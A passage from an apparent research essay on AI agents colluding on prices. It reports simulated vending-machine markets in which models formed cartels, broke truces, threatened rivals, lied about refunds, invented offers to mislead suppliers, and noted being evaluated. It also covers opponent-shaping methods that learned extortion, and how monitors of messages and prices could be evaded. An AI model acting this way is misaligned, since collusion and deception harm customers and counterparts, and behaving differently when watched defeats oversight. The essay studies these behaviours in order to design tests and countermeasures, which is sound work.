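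Another fair objection is that the harm from high prices is limited. In the simplest market from the first section, customers gain 0.5 in total if the price equals cost. At the monopoly price they gain 0.125, so collusion costs them 0.375. The sellers receive 0.25 of this, and the rest is lost because some customers stop buying. Customers can never lose more than the original 0.5, because they can refuse to buy.

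Small losses can add up across many markets, but that doesn't make them catastrophic. Hammond and colleagues warn of possible catastrophic outcomes in markets and refer to the crash of May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. But they also report that later studies found trading algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. A crash of this kind is a feedback loop, not collusion, so it is little evidence of how much harm collusion could do.

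Customers can limit the harm from price collusion only if they can see the price and walk away. A company that relies on an AI checker has no comparable protection, because it may not know that anything is wrong. This is a good reason to worry about collusion outside markets, but pricing experiments cannot show how likely or how serious it would be.

Finally, results from small learners in simple markets may be weak evidence of how advanced agents would behave. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most work on AI collusion is speculative or limited to simple settings. Language models are a somewhat better comparison, because they are general-purpose and many of them also charged high prices. But only one of the nine models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices punished undercutting, so the evidence that such models enforce high prices is much weaker.

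The simple experiments show that agents can harm outsiders without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate, but not how often more advanced agents would do so. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but think that more capable systems could make collusion worse. The pricing results are mixed on this. Neural-network learners mostly priced more competitively than Q-learners, while the one prompted language model that punished undercutting, GPT-5.2, was a recent reasoning model.

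## Training and testing AI agents for collusion

A developer has to put several of its agents in the same market to find out whether they collude. Vending-Bench Arena simulates such a market. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers and setting its own prices. The agents can e-mail each other, so the Arena tests explicit collusion and provides little evidence about agents that can't communicate.

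### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, the company that built the Arena, tests AI models in simulated businesses and publishes the results in posts such as *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, which makes undercutting very profitable. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), three agents in one test were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If each machine would have served a third of the customers at $2.15, a seller that serves all of them at $2.14 earns almost three times as much until the others respond.

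Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel earlier in the year. Claude World reports that it recruited all three rivals, including another Claude model, and that they agreed on prices of $2.50 and $3.00. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five later runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and initiated every cartel. Andon Labs then compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in 24 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the number of broken truces in the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

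| Model | Price agreements in the Arena | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Recruited all three rivals | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted invitations from Fable 5 | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Initiated every cartel in five runs | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| GPT-5.5 | Accepted none in five runs | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price | Broke 2 truces |
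| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined agreements | Broke 11 truces |
| Kimi K3 | Agreed to a minimum price | Broke 1 truce |

These numbers are small. A model that joined a cartel in 40% of runs would have an 8% chance of joining none in five, so GPT-5.5 may be more likely to join cartels than it appears. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least as large as 9 to 4 would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But its e-mails were also more than twice as likely to concern coordination, so the number of e-mails doesn't fully explain the difference.

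The truce counts are harder to interpret, because a model that joins more truces has more of them to break. Breaking a truce is dishonest, but it helps customers, who pay less when a cartel collapses. Opus 5 could therefore look worse than Kimi K3 as a business partner while doing less harm to the public.

Two features of the simulation probably make agreements less stable than they would be in a real market. First, the agents know that it ends after a year. An agent that undercuts the others on the last day can't be punished later, which also weakens the reason to cooperate on the day before. Second, the prompt can make the agents compete on relative profit. When the company tested Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on that model's system card. An agent whose only goal is to finish ahead of its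 rivals gains nothing from a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally, but it gains a lot from betraying one.

Some agents tried to hold their cartels together. After one agreement, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Andon Labs found that it frequently threatened a price war if others did not keep to the agreed prices. In one e-mail to a rival, Opus 4.8 said that it and another seller had far larger reserves and that the rival would run out of money first. The small language-model traders that Tran and Yu allowed to send messages never made such threats. However, Opus 4.8's threats do not show that it would have carried them out, or that a price war would have cost the rival more than it gained by undercutting.

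Fable 5 proposed cartels but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A seller outside a cartel can profit by undercutting the members, which might explain why GPT-5.5 did better. But Fable 5 also did worse than an older Claude model at running a vending machine without competing agents, so it may simply have been a weaker manager.

### What Anthropic changed in training

Anthropic attributes some of the misbehavior to a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic left this part out of Opus 4.8's training. According to Anderson's review of multi-agent incidents, Claude then stopped forming cartels in a business simulation.

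In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided markets, though less often than earlier models. The improvement was clearer for other kinds of misconduct. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, but the testers found no such deceptive or power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.8.

The evidence fits Anthropic's explanation but does not isolate the cause, because two versions of a model differ in many ways. Testing the explanation would require training two models identically except for the business component and running both in the same markets. Fable 5 frequently formed cartels in results reported less than two weeks after those for Opus 4.8. It may have received similar training, or something else in its training may have had the same effect.

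Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supposed membership. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. One would expect these results from a model with less practice against dishonest counterparts. But part of the decline came from the maximum reasoning setting, and Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered it. The testers suspect that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its records more often.

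If the business training did cause both effects, removing it would be a crude remedy. Firms want agents that can recognize a fake supplier and bargain hard, and neither ability requires fixing prices with competitors.

The models also gave different reasons for their choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, rejected collusion on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 tended to decline when it expected bad consequences, for example because a plan was "probably against the rules". In another run, it considered whether a rival might report it, concluded that the simulation allowed coordination by message, and went ahead. Fable 5 first called price fixing unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognized that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act but still moved towards similar coordination.

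These models already knew what the law forbids, so teaching them the law would not be enough. But the agents were often aware that they were in a simulation, which may have changed their behavior. The results could be too pessimistic if the agents misbehaved because they believed no real customers existed. They could also be too optimistic if a model behaved well because it expected someone to be checking. Andon Labs also speculates that Fable 5's limits may depend on how easily others would detect an act rather than on how much harm it does, since the model was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud.

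### Reciprocity in a dilemma and in a market

Training agents to avoid business misconduct is difficult partly because developers want them to cooperate in other situations. An agent that returns favours and responds to betrayal can share a fishing lake without overfishing it, but the same behaviour can also support a cartel.

A method published in 2018 shows how closely the two are connected. Jakob Foerster and colleagues called it learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its own rule as if the other agent's rule would stay the same. A LOLA learner instead takes into account that the other agent is also learning. If θ_A and θ_B are the two agents' rules and V_A and V_B their long-run profits, it tries to raise

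$$V_A(\theta_A,\;\theta_B+\Delta\theta_B),\qquad \Delta\theta_B=\eta\,\frac{\partial V_B}{\partial\theta_B}$$

where Δθ_B is the change that B's next learning step will make to its rule, and η is the size of that step. A cannot set B's rule, but it can change what B finds profitable and so influence what B learns.

In the market with profits of 5, 3, 8 and 1, suppose that seller A copies B's last price in half of all periods and prices low in the rest, while B prices high half the time at random. A then earns 4.88 per period on average. If A copies B in 60% of periods instead, its profit falls to 4.75 because it prices low less often. An ordinary learner would therefore copy less.

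But copying also changes B's incentives. B gains nothing by pricing high slightly more often when A copies half the time, but it does gain when A copies 60% of the time, because A matches more of B's high prices. With a step size of 0.2, B's next learning step raises its share of high prices from 50% to 58%, and A's profit rises to 5.00. A LOLA learner accounts for this learning step and so copies more. Many such steps lead towards tit-for-tat.

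Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners usually learned tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and earned nearly as much as two agents that always cooperate, while ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. Researchers who study cooperation regard the LOLA result as a success. But two sellers face the same payoff structure, and tit-for-tat lets them keep prices high by matching every undercut. Bertrand and colleagues studied the same game and called its cooperative outcome collusion.

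LOLA needs to know, or estimate, how the other agent learns. Christopher Lu and colleagues removed this requirement in 2022 with model-free opponent shaping, in which an agent learns by trial and error how its behavior affects the other agent over many learning steps. Two such agents cooperated with each other. Against an ordinary learner, such an agent learned to extort, inducing the learner to cooperate while taking more than an equal share. The ability to influence another learner can therefore be used at that learner's expense, apart from any effect on customers.

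A payoff table for two sellers leaves out their customers, so an agent trained only on such payoffs cannot learn when cooperation harms someone else. Removing reciprocity would make agents worse partners wherever people want them to cooperate. Developers would have to train agents to reciprocate with colleagues but compete with rivals, and the agents would have to recognize which situation they are in. This is easy when a rival proposes a minimum price by e-mail, but much harder when the agent sees only the rival's public price, because matching that price could be a way to compete for customers or to reward the rival for keeping prices high.

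### A test for collusion without messages

The Arena could test for tacit collusion with some changes, most obviously closing the e-mail channel and any other place where agents can leave each other notes. The testers also know how the simulated customers choose, so they could calculate the Nash and monopoly prices and report a price index. A high final balance is a poor substitute for this index because it also depends on bargaining with suppliers and keeping the machine full.

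To check for enforcement, testers could force one agent to cut its prices halfway through the year and apply Tran and Yu's paired-copy test. They should repeat the test many times because language models behave partly at random. The cuts should vary in size and last from a day to several weeks, because a rival might ignore a small or brief cut but punish a lasting one. Testers would compare the rival's reaction with that of a programmed seller that maximises only its current profit.

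The choice of rivals could determine the result, so the tests need to set the agent against copies of itself, models from other developers, a seller that persistently undercuts, and one that starts at a high price and matches cuts. Changing the currency unit and the wording of the prompt would show whether a high price is a response to market conditions or to a particular number or phrase.

Such a test would need more than five runs. Testers would need 29 runs for each combination of rivals and prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collusive market from a model that colludes in 10% of markets. Models take a long time to complete a year in the Arena, so it would be better to start with a simpler pricing market and reserve the full simulation for models that cause concern there.

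The agents would also have to treat the market as real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which describes the developer's safety tests of the model, reports some concerning hints that the model was aware of being evaluated, though the effects on behavior appeared modest. An agent that suspects it is being tested might refuse to collude for that reason alone. Testers could reduce the problem by using records from real shops, but a convincing market is harder to build when the agents can question suppliers and notice implausible answers.

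Anthropic's system cards already include several kinds of multi-agent test. The card for Mythos Preview covers the Arena. The card for Opus 4.8 has a section on external testing by Andon Labs and, under capabilities, three headings on multi-agent work that cover web research, programming and the software that connects agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists the same three capability topics but has no section for Andon Labs. No heading in either Opus card refers to pricing or collusion. The capability tests measure how well agents work together for one user, not how they treat a competitor's agents.

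According to the card, Opus 5 is Anthropic's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of its behavior. In the Arena, it invented competing offers to mislead suppliers, discussed minimum prices and broke 11 truces. The two findings are compatible because the audit covers many kinds of behavior and the Arena puts unusual pressure on agents to make money. But a good score on the audit evidently did not predict how Opus 5 would treat its competitors in a simulated market.

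### Instructions, training rivals and monitoring

The easiest countermeasure is to tell an agent to compete. Fish and colleagues found in their auctions that wording can have a large effect, but the prompt that made bidders compete directed them towards a profitable strategy they might otherwise have neglected, without forbidding anything.

A plain prohibition seems to be weaker. *Institutional AI* used the market where two firms produce two goods to compare 90 runs without any rules, 90 in which the prompt prohibited collusion, and 90 in which a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties according to public rules. The prohibition brought no reliable improvement. With monitoring and penalties, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. Opus 4.8's tendency to decline when it saw a risk of consequences is consistent with this result, since enforcement reduces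 the profit from collusion and an instruction alone does not.

This is encouraging evidence for monitoring, but the simulated market made the monitor's task easy. Its designers knew the firms' costs and the demand for each good, so they could calculate what competition would look like. A monitor in a real market might lack this information and penalise an agent that was only responding to higher costs. Someone with authority over every seller would also have to impose the penalties. A marketplace operator may have that authority, but a developer usually controls only its own model, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to buy a stricter model.

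Developers can also change which rivals an agent meets in training. Q-learners that trained with one partner mostly failed to keep prices high with another. Training with varied rivals might therefore prevent agents from settling into a private arrangement, but it could also make collusion easier. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Marissa Weis and colleagues trained agents against a diverse group of opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to adapt to whichever opponent they met, which led them to influence each other towards cooperation. The same training in a market could produce agents able to reach a high price with rivals they have never met.

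How the rivals behave probably matters more than how many kinds there are. In Tran and Yu's experiments, a small model learned to match price cuts when it trained against a seller that often undercut it. To teach competition, a developer would instead need rivals that keep undercutting even after a price war, so that retaliation is never profitable. An agent trained only against such rivals might still cooperate with one that can be deterred. There is no direct evidence yet on how well this training carries over to new markets.

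Monitoring can also include reading the agents' messages and reasoning. This would have caught much of what happened in the Arena, where Fable 5 wrote that a plan was "technically collusion" before proceeding. It is less useful for detecting tacit collusion, because a model can keep prices high without saying why, and a model that writes about price wars may never start one. Training a model to avoid such language could remove the evidence without changing its prices.

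Monitoring prices avoids this problem but requires data from several sellers at once. A developer whose model serves competing firms may be better placed to collect that data than any of those firms. It could check whether copies of its model raise prices together and whether one copy reacts when another undercuts it. But this would mean combining competitors' confidential information, and if any of that information reached the pricing agents, the developer would become the kind of shared vendor that courts are already examining. It would be safer to keep the monitoring data away from the pricing agents and have the developer report to someone outside the market, such as an auditor.
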